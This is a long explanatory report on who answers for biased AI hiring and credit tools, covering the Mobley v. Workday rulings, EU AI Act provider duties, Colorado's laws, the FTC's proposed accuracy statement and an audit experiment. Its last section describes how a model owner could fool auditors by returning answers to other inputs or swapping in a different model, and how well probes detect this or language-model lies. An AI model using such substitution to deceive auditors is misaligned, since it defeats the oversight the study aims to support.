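Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Before the hearing on the amended complaint, she asked both sides in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions* (2024) whether he had alleged that Workday's tools take an active part in decisions or merely automate criteria "preset by employers".

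Judge Lin ruled on July 12, 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. The federal laws against job discrimination by race, sex, age and disability all define an "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin held that this covers an outside company to which employers delegate one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated this function to it. For example, he alleged that one employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person read his application. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, Lin had to assume that his allegations were true.

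The judge explained the limits of the ruling by contrasting Workday's tools with spreadsheets and email. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out every applicant over 40, the spreadsheet's vendor is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. The same is true of an email provider whose service the employer uses to send rejections. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

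Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Judge Lin replied with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without its customers knowing. Because Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, nobody would be liable under Workday's reading.

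That gap is narrower for the claims still in the case. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing about it or intending it, so applicants could already sue the employers. The ruling also lets them sue the company that can change the model, which borrowers cannot do under fair lending law.

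### Whose applications the age claim covers

Mobley next asked to tell other applicants about his age claim so that they could join it. Lin agreed on May 16, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The collective consists of people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and meet three conditions:

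1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

The collective excludes applicants whom the platform screened only on criteria the employer chose. In that situation, Lin wrote, Workday "would be no different from an excel spreadsheet operated by the employer". In July 2025 she added applicants screened by HiredScore's features, although Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms.

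Members do not have to show they would have got the job. To seek an order stopping the practice, they need only show that a discriminatory tool kept them from competing on equal terms and that they intend to apply through Workday again. Their qualifications could still affect any claim for money. Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the definition would exclude many of them, and that the large scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

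### Three ways to set up the same tool

Suppose our bank hires tellers through a platform like Workday's. It switches on the vendor's matching feature, keeps the default settings and invites the applicants the software recommends. The rulings are clearest about this arrangement. A rejected applicant can sue the vendor as the bank's agent, and the bank cannot escape liability by saying it delegated the decision. The applicant would still have to prove that the tool had a disparate impact.

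Now suppose the bank sets its own cut-off. If it tells the platform to reject everyone with less than two years of cash-handling experience, and no AI scores the applicants, the vendor is like the spreadsheet company and only the bank is responsible for the result. But if the bank applies its cut-off to the vendor's labels, both companies have shaped the outcome. Suppose, for example, that 100 people aged 40 and over and 100 younger people apply.

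| Vendor's label | Aged 40 and over | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 30 |
| Good | 40 | 35 |
| Fair or low | 40 | 35 |

If the bank interviews only "strong" applicants, 20% of the older group and 30% of the younger group get interviews, a ratio of 0.67. If it also interviews "good" applicants, the rates are 60% and 65%, and the ratio is 0.92. The vendor's labels are the same in both cases, but the bank's choice determines whether the result passes the four-fifths test.

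The rulings leave open how to divide responsibility for that gap. Lin held that the collective can stand even if employers give Workday's results different weight. But she told the parties to work out which labels count as a recommendation, so a rejected applicant labeled "good" may or may not belong to the collective. She also postponed deciding whether employers' preferences, more than Workday's algorithms, cause any disparity.

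No ruling in the case deals with the third configuration, in which another company adds a fairness correction to the vendor's score. Suppose a bank interviews only applicants whose adjusted score is above 0.65. The correction lowers a man's score from 0.66 to 0.63 and raises a woman's from 0.58 to 0.62, so the bank rejects both.

The man would have had an interview without the correction, so his complaint is against the adjuster and the bank that hired it. Lin considered which function an employer had delegated, not how the agent performed it. By that reasoning, an adjuster whose correction decides who advances could be the bank's agent too. If the correction depended on sex, he could also invoke section 703(l), the federal ban on altering test results by group.

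The woman might blame the vendor for a low score and the adjuster for too small a correction. The vendor could reply that the bank saw only the corrected score, whereas the collective covers people whose AI result reached the employer. If the bank had written the correction itself, the vendor could also call that correction one of the employer's own criteria. A court could hold all three companies responsible, or only the bank and the adjuster. Their contracts might settle who ultimately pays, but could not stop an applicant who signed none of them from suing.

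### Who holds the evidence

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know how the software treated applicants of different groups. Those records sit on Workday's servers but belong to its customers, who own "all right, title and interest" in their content under Workday's standard contract, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). A party to a lawsuit must produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused on May 29, 2026, to make Workday hand over the records.

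The contract lets Workday produce a customer's data under a court order. In 2025 Lin had pointed to that clause as a way to identify people who should receive notice, though she did not decide its limits. Beeler held that the clause doesn't give Workday control of the data, because Workday has no legal right to obtain it on demand. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed customers, some told them to ask Workday instead.

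Lin then sent back the question of whether Workday at least possesses the data. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the court decided it does not, because the records are in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing.

The vendor has the model, each employer has its own applicants' data, and neither may be able to show the whole effect. Suppose an employer has 30 older and 30 younger applicants for a job, and the software recommends 9 of the older applicants and 12 of the younger ones. The ratio of the recommendation rates is 0.75, but the gap of ten percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 12, so it could easily be chance. If 100 employers had the same figures, the standard error for their combined data would be about 1.2 points, and chance could not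 plausibly explain the gap. The employer cannot see the other 99 sets of records, and the vendor can say that its contracts keep it from using them. The plaintiffs would have to collect the records from each employer and compare applicants within each job, since pooled totals can be misleading.

### Why the bias tests stay secret

Workday had run its own bias tests on Candidate Skills Match, and the plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results. Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects all three. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, the main purpose was to get legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to any regulator. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that she relied on an earlier ruling that raw data are not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can reveal legal thinking. On June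 24 Lin called the privilege decision "well-reasoned" and let it stand.

The privilege also has a practical justification, because a vendor, like a lender, may decide not to test if it expects the results to be used as evidence against it.

The plaintiffs objected that data scientists write test code as engineering work, and that privilege covers communications with lawyers, not facts. Houston Harbaugh quotes their argument that assigning an attorney to a datafile doesn't make technical work privileged. The plaintiffs also argued that Workday should not be able to hide the results of bias testing it had advertised in a public fact sheet. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. According to Houston Harbaugh, Workday would risk losing the privilege if it used favourable results in its defence.

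The objection has some merit. Less than a month after the ruling, Workday told Reuters, "We rigorously test our products as part of our Responsible AI program". That sounds like ordinary quality control, although the company may also run tests that are not privileged. Customers and applicants hear that the product passed its tests, but they cannot check how.

The two rulings together harm the plaintiffs more than either would alone. With the applicant data, they could run their own tests and would not need Workday's. Access to Workday's tests would make them less dependent on records from hundreds of employers.

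Beeler did order Workday to produce the federal reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. Those reports may help show what Workday knew about possible disparities. But figures on one company's employees are weak evidence of how the software affected applicants at thousands of other companies.

Strydom points out that employers cannot rely on a vendor's tests to defend their own decisions, so an employer that wants to show its screening is fair will need its own evidence. The audits New York City requires provide some evidence, but none on age.

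### California's claims and regulations, and Connecticut's law

On June 22, 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday had argued that the Act doesn't cover people outside California who apply for jobs outside California. Law360 (2026) reported that Lin called this position "odd" at the hearing. She ruled that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. She also ruled that applying the Act to conduct inside the state is not extraterritorial, wherever the applicant lives.

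The judge also held that Workday's liability under the Act does not depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she followed a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, under which an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities. In 2024 she had dismissed a claim that Workday aided its customers' discrimination, partly because Mobley had not named any employer that discriminated. The new claims do not require this, which matters because the plaintiffs have so little data from individual employers.

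California's regulations on automated hiring tools, in force since October 1, 2025, support the same approach. They define an agent as anyone who carries out an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including screening applicants through an automated system, and treat the agent as an employer. They also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence. A vendor that keeps its tests privileged may therefore have less evidence to use in its defence.

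*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new Connecticut law, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from defending themselves against discrimination claims by saying that they used automated technology. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but this does not guarantee protection. If our bank were in Connecticut, it could not avoid liability by blaming the vendor's score or the adjuster's correction. The rule does not settle what the vendor or the adjuster would owe the bank.

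### The hearing in March 2027

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break it up and to deny the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, which contain Workday's arguments, not findings by the court.

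Workday argues that there is no common practice to judge. Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each of Workday's more than 11,500 customers decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. Each customer's recruiters and hiring managers then decide whom to reject. Lin postponed considering this division of labour in 2025, and it is probably Workday's best argument against a single trial for everyone.

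Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case. That argument is less persuasive, because the evidence would be in its customers' accounts. Workday told the court in 2025 that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score with a customer's consent.

The plaintiffs may find causation the hardest thing to prove. Workday says their expert offered no opinion on it and did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years as a substitute. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This makes rejections alone weaker evidence of discrimination, but it does not show that the software didn't discriminate. A proper test would compare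 the rates at which older and younger applicants advance, with and without the feature.

As of late November 2026, Lin was scheduled to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each member would have to sue individually and get records from the employers that rejected them. If she keeps it together, the plaintiffs will still have to prove that Workday's AI disadvantages older applicants.

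## Laws that say who answers for a changed model: the EU, Colorado and the US federal government

The judge in *Mobley v. Workday* has to use decades-old statutes to decide whether a software vendor answers for employers' rejections of job applicants. The European Union and Colorado wrote new laws that divide duties between the company that builds an AI system and the company that uses it. The EU has since postponed its main rules, and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect. The US federal government argues that such laws can push companies to make their models less truthful.

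### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls the model owner the provider and the user the deployer. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, including software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness.

Suppose our bank is in the EU and licenses its scoring model from the same software company. The company must manage the system's risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate. Article 10 also requires the company to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Before selling the system, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. Providers of credit and hiring systems generally do this themselves.

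The bank has fewer duties. Under Article 26 it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it uses the system. It must also make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and warn the provider if the system appears dangerous. A separate article requires a bank that scores individual borrowers to assess the effects on their fundamental rights. But Article 26 does not require the bank to compare approval rates between groups, and the Act, unlike Meta's settlement, sets no numerical limit on the gap.

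### When somebody else becomes the provider

Article 25 covers changes by anyone other than the original provider. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, makes another company the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
2. It makes a "substantial modification" to the system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

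An adjuster would be in the first situation if it licensed the software company's scoring system, added a correction and sold the package under its own brand, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. The law firm CMS (2026) gives an example of the third situation, in which an employer may become a provider because its recruiting team uses Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores and shortlists candidates.

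The second situation is harder to recognise. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

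In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a tool that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider and require it to carry out a new conformity assessment.

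### What the first provider must hand over

Once another company becomes the provider, the original one no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate closely with the new provider. Under amendments adopted in July 2026, this includes giving the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, warning it about known limitations and failures, and granting it targeted technical access for testing and validation. A company that refuses can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

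This gives the new provider more than black-box access, but not necessarily the model's weights or training data. Article 25 also protects trade secrets, but does not specify what happens if the new provider needs a document that the original provider considers secret.

The original provider does not have to help under this rule if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exception suits a general-purpose assistant but makes little sense for a credit-scoring model, which is already high-risk. A bank that substantially modified such a model should therefore still be able to demand the original provider's help.

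### A moved threshold, an added correction and a retrained model

How Article 25 applies to the changes described in earlier sections depends heavily on what the software company planned for.

| Change | Bank probably remains a deployer if | Bank may become the provider if |
|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold | It sets the threshold outside the vendor's system, or within a range the vendor assessed | It moves a setting inside the system beyond that range |
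| Added correction | The vendor assessed the system with such a correction | The correction significantly changes errors or gaps in a way the vendor did not assess |
| Retrained model | The vendor retrains it, or planned for the bank to do so | It retrains the model on new kinds of data |

If the software company returns only a score, and the bank compares that score with its own threshold, moving the threshold arguably does not change the AI system. But Schnurr treats the legal answer as unclear when the cut-off is inside the vendor's product. In Schnurr's example, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings to lower the shortlist cut-off and alter the scoring weights. This changes neither the code nor the training data, but it may change the risks.

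An added correction might count as a substantial modification even if it improves the model. The AI Act's definition covers changes that affect compliance, whether the effect is good or bad. Schnurr suggests that official guidance might count any change that significantly affects bias, which a fairness correction is meant to do. But under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product rules, the test is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. By that test, a correction that narrowed a gap with little loss of accuracy would not be substantial, but one that narrowed the gap for women and widened it for older applicants might be.

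The adjuster may also have its own duties. Its correction can be a machine-learning model that helps decide who gets credit, so an adjuster that sells it under its own name could be the provider of a separate high-risk system. If the software company builds the correction into its product instead, the adjuster becomes a supplier, and Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the software company needs to comply.

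Retraining is the change most likely to count as a substantial modification, but some retraining is routine. Schnurr gives the example of an employer that regularly retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across groups. Such retraining is not a substantial modification if the provider planned for it and the results stay within the limits the provider assessed. If the provider did not plan for it, nobody can yet say how large a shift would make it a substantial modification.

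A provider can therefore influence how many of its customers take on a provider's duties. An assessment that covers many cut-offs, corrections and updates costs more at the start, but it lets customers make those changes without becoming providers. If the assessment is narrow, customers who make changes it doesn't cover have to do that work themselves.

Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause problems together. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. The first provider improves its estimates in a planned update, but the second system then performs worse because it was tested on the old estimates. The same could happen to a fairness correction after the owner updates its model. Neither company would have made a substantial modification by itself, and the Act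 gives no clear rule for the combination.

These rules may discourage a bank from fixing a biased score, because correcting it may turn the bank from a deployer into a provider, with all of a provider's duties. Leaving the bias in place is also risky, since EU equality law applies either way. The bank can correct the score without the extra paperwork only if it persuades the vendor to plan for the correction. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on duties along the supply chain.

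### Permission to use sensitive data

Finding a gap between ethnic groups requires data on ethnicity. EU data protection law forbids companies to process this and other "special categories" of personal data, including religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so companies can usually compare results for men and women without an exception.

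Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process these data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Our bank can now use it without becoming a provider. The Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be necessary, but Parliament and the member states restored the test of "strict necessity", as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains.

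A company that relies on the permission must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
3. Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the company documents that access.
4. The company does not transfer the data to other parties or give them access.
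5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. It records why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

The fourth condition causes trouble when the bank wants an outside adjuster or auditor. EU data protection law does not usually count a contractor that acts on a company's instructions as a "third party". But Article 4a refers to "other parties" without defining them, so the bank cannot be sure that it may share ethnicity data with such a contractor. The bank would be safer running the adjuster's software on its own computers to fit the correction, and giving the adjuster only group totals too coarse to identify anyone.

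The fifth condition suits a single correction better than continuous monitoring. If the owner updates its model a year later, the bank may have deleted the data it needs to refit the correction and would then have to collect it again. Loosening either condition, however, would give applicants less protection from having their ethnicity stored and passed around.

Article 4a lets a European bank that meets its conditions ask applicants about their ethnicity to test for bias, whereas most US lenders have to estimate race from names and addresses. It does not require a deployer to look for bias, nor does it make it lawful to set a lower threshold for one ethnic group, which equality law still governs.

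### Later dates, and a reason to leave old models alone

The Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for hiring, credit and similar uses to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. Articles 10, 25 and 26 therefore do not yet bind providers and deployers of high-risk systems. The permission in Article 4a already applies, so companies can test for bias before they are required to.

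EU lawmakers gave late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

Systems on the market before December 2, 2027 are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after that date. If the software company first sells its scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to banks in 2030 without meeting those rules. A company that retrained an old model to be fairer might therefore have to comply fully, while a competitor that left its model alone would not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't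 changed.

### Adapting a general-purpose model

A bank might build its scoring tool on a large language model that another company trained for many purposes. The Act has separate rules for providers of these general-purpose models, and the Commission published guidelines on these rules on July 18, 2025. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares them with an earlier draft.

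Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For an original that took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the bank would become a provider only if its own training used more than 10²⁴. Adapting the model to a few thousand past loan files might use 10²⁰, or one ten-thousandth of the threshold. If the bank cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models in the most powerful class. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model answers only for its own changes.

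Computing power is fairly easy to measure but a poor guide to fairness, since a small amount of extra training can change how a model treats different groups. The test also applies only to the general-purpose model. If the bank turns that model into a tool for scoring loan applicants, Article 25 makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing power it used. It is less clear what happens if personnel staff use an ordinary AI assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees, and then do the ranking themselves. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

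Raman, Shen and colleagues argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that deployers are better placed than providers to judge fairness. The provider of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or transcribe court hearings. If a speech-recognition model makes more mistakes with some dialects, that may be a nuisance in one setting, but in court the errors can enter the official record and affect a case. The researchers therefore oppose requiring every model to meet a fixed fairness ratio such as 80%. They want providers to disclose whom they supply and to support research on how their design choices affect fairness later on. Deployers would share information about their users and test the system where people use it.

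Their argument is persuasive for general-purpose models, but less so for a credit or hiring model, whose owner knows what it is for. A deployer can also know the setting and still be unable to fix the model, as with the hospitals whose risk score predicted cost instead of illness. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that better research might justify giving companies earlier in the chain more responsibility.

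### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 Act would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact. Developers would have had to tell their customers about the system's training data, known risks and testing. Deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year, and offer people an explanation and an appeal after an unfavourable decision.

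The Act also treated anyone who substantially modified a system as a developer, but defined substantial modification more narrowly than the EU does. The change had to be deliberate and create a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. An adjuster whose correction narrowed one gap without opening another would probably not have met this definition. The narrower definition avoided discouraging corrections, but the adjuster would still have had to test for new gaps to know whether it applied.

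Colorado's 2024 Act never took effect. The state first postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | High-risk AI systems | Automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions |
| Specific duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None |
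| Annual impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Main duties that remain | – | Disclosure, documentation and record-keeping |
| Start date | June 30, 2026, after postponement | January 1, 2027 |

Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. By the date the law takes effect, the attorney general must also adopt rules that clarify the required disclosures, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay that date.

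In early December 2026, neither AI law binds companies in Colorado, although older laws against discrimination still do. From January, a rejected borrower should be able to learn more about the tool that influenced the decision. But if the tool's results are unequal, the new law will not itself require the developer or the deployer to make them more equal.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, reflected in federal efforts to override state AI laws and in the EU's delay. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, industry critics had objected to the Act's broad scope, cost and uncertainty.

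### The federal case against altered outputs

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order cited Colorado's law as an example of state rules that could make AI models give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Tech Policy Press).

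The commission published its answer on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, after a 2–0 vote. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues from buyers' expectations that a company may deceive consumers and break section 5 of the FTC Act if it sells an AI system as accurate but secretly steers the results toward another goal. This applies even if the company is trying to comply with a state law. The commission named Colorado's revised Act, although the revision had removed the duty to prevent discrimination.

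In the credit example, the commission's concern would arise if an adjuster raised our applicant's score from 0.81 to 0.85 and the adjuster's client sold the new figure to the bank as her chance of repayment. If about 81 in 100 similar applicants repay, the new figure is too high, and the bank may lose money by relying on it. Section 5 gives the FTC no authority over banks, so its case would be against the company that sold the score.

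The FTC Act does not expressly override state law. PPC Land reports that the commission argues the Act does so by implication where the two directly conflict, because a state cannot order a company to break a federal statute. But the commission accepts that a company may avoid deception by truthfully disclosing what its model aims to do. If the adjuster labels 0.85 as a fairness-adjusted score and shows the original score beside it, the adjuster can probably obey both laws. Disclosure weakens the claim that the laws conflict, unless the commission demands a disclosure that a company cannot practically make.

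Civil liberties groups went further when the commission asked for comments. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the government the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also argued that the commission cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place, and that such a vague policy would let officials pressure companies informally. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, said it was false to suggest that a company could deceive consumers by complying with a state AI law.

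The statement was still a proposal when comments closed on July 31, 2026. A final policy statement would show companies how the commission intends to apply the law, but it would not bind the courts. The Justice Department had already joined a federal lawsuit against Colorado's earlier Act on April 24. Colorado replaced that Act three weeks later, before it could take effect, so the courts may never decide whether the old Act's duty to prevent discrimination was lawful.

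### What accuracy leaves open

The federal government objects to fairness rules on the assumption that they distort a model's otherwise truthful output. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), replies that this assumption is wrong about how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The builder has already chosen what to predict, which data to use, and which errors matter most. The hospital risk score would have been more truthful about what the hospitals cared about if it had predicted illness instead of cost.

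Two models can also be equally accurate overall but make their mistakes on different people. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 80 people in group A and 60 in group B would repay.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: repayers refused | 4 | 10 |
| Group A: defaulters approved | 4 | 4 |
| Group B: repayers refused | 20 | 14 |
| Group B: defaulters approved | 4 | 4 |
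| Correct decisions | 168 of 200 | 168 of 200 |
| Approved in group A | 80 | 74 |
| Approved in group B | 44 | 50 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The models approve the same number of borrowers and the same number of defaulters, so a lender earns the same from either if the loans are alike. A lender that chooses Model 2 has not suppressed a true answer, and part of the disparity under Model 1 was unnecessary. However, six creditworthy people in group A lose their loans under Model 2, and they may reasonably ask why the lender preferred Model 2's mistakes to Model 1's.

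The FTC's objection is stronger when the fairer model is less accurate, or when an adjuster changes a well-calibrated probability and presents the result as the same thing. It is weakest against a bank that lowers its threshold for everybody, because the model's scores don't change. The commission is also concerned about decisions. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the proposed statement warns that Colorado's law could make a company suppress a correct result in favour of one designed to avoid a disparity. But whether a refusal is "correct" depends on the lender's threshold as well as the score.

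## How much an auditor must see, and how to prove that the audited model is the one in use

Auditors of commercial models get very different levels of access. Upstart's monitor could retrain versions of the lending model inside the company's systems, while New York City's hiring audits need only the outcomes and each applicant's group. With plenty of outcomes, an auditor can often measure a gap between groups, but outcomes are much weaker evidence that the model being tested is the one that makes the real decisions.

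### An experiment with access, queries and computing

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra access helps an auditor compared with extra queries or extra computing. They used a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit, in place of a human auditor.

The probe had one of five levels of access. At the lowest level, it received only the model's yes-or-no answer. The next level added the raw score behind the answer. The other three added the model's hidden layers, the stages between input and answer, starting with the one nearest the answer. The number of adjustable parameters in the probe served as the measure of computing capacity.

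| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers |
| Question for the probe | How far apart are two groups' rates of favourable answers? | Does the reported answer belong to this query? |
| Queries | 4 to 100 per estimate | 1 to 1,400 per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
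| Measure of success | Average error of the estimate | Chance of rating a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one |

For the first task, the researchers trained each classifier on its own artificial data. They rewarded some classifiers for a gap between groups and penalised others for one, so the gaps varied widely. The probe's error was how far its estimate was from the true gap. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries, a large probe that saw only yes-or-no answers was already quite accurate.

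A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from those answers. The main source of error is having too few of them.

The second task gave the opposite result. The researchers manipulated an answer by replacing it with the model's response to a similar artificial person who had received the opposite answer with about the same confidence. A probe given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries it had. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the answer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Full access therefore brought the average to about 0.69 (a perfect detector would score 1). More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely did.

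The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still contains some information about the person in the model's input. If that information does not match the query, the probe can detect the mismatch.

### What small artificial models can show

Each classifier had only five inputs and was trained on data about a few thousand artificial people. Goyal and colleagues warn that their curves do not represent every audit. A third experiment tested lie detection in four large language models. Probes with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on other kinds.

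The probes were also trained on 1,155 models whose true gaps the researchers knew, an advantage no real auditor would have. Computing power helped partly because the probes had to learn how to estimate a gap, whereas a real auditor can subtract one approval rate from another in a spreadsheet. With 100 queries, the probe in the main results had 5,450 inputs, so the smallest probes had layers only one or two units wide and could hardly work.

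The manipulation test covers only cases where the owner returns the answer to a different input. If the owner instead ran the auditor's query through a different, fairer model, the hidden layers would match the query, and the probe would have no mismatch to detect. The experiment is good evidence that yes-or-no answers can hide manipulation, but it does not show that access to hidden layers would expose a substituted model.

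### How many people an audit needs

Even with honest answers, a small sample can badly misstate a gap. If the two groups' approval rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, in random samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the usual 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

Suppose an auditor finds that our bank approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points and an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.75.

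| People in each group | Margin of error | Plausible range for the gap | Plausible range for the AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.7 points | 1.3 to 28.7 points | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| 2,000 | ±3.1 points | 11.9 to 18.1 points | 0.71 to 0.80 |

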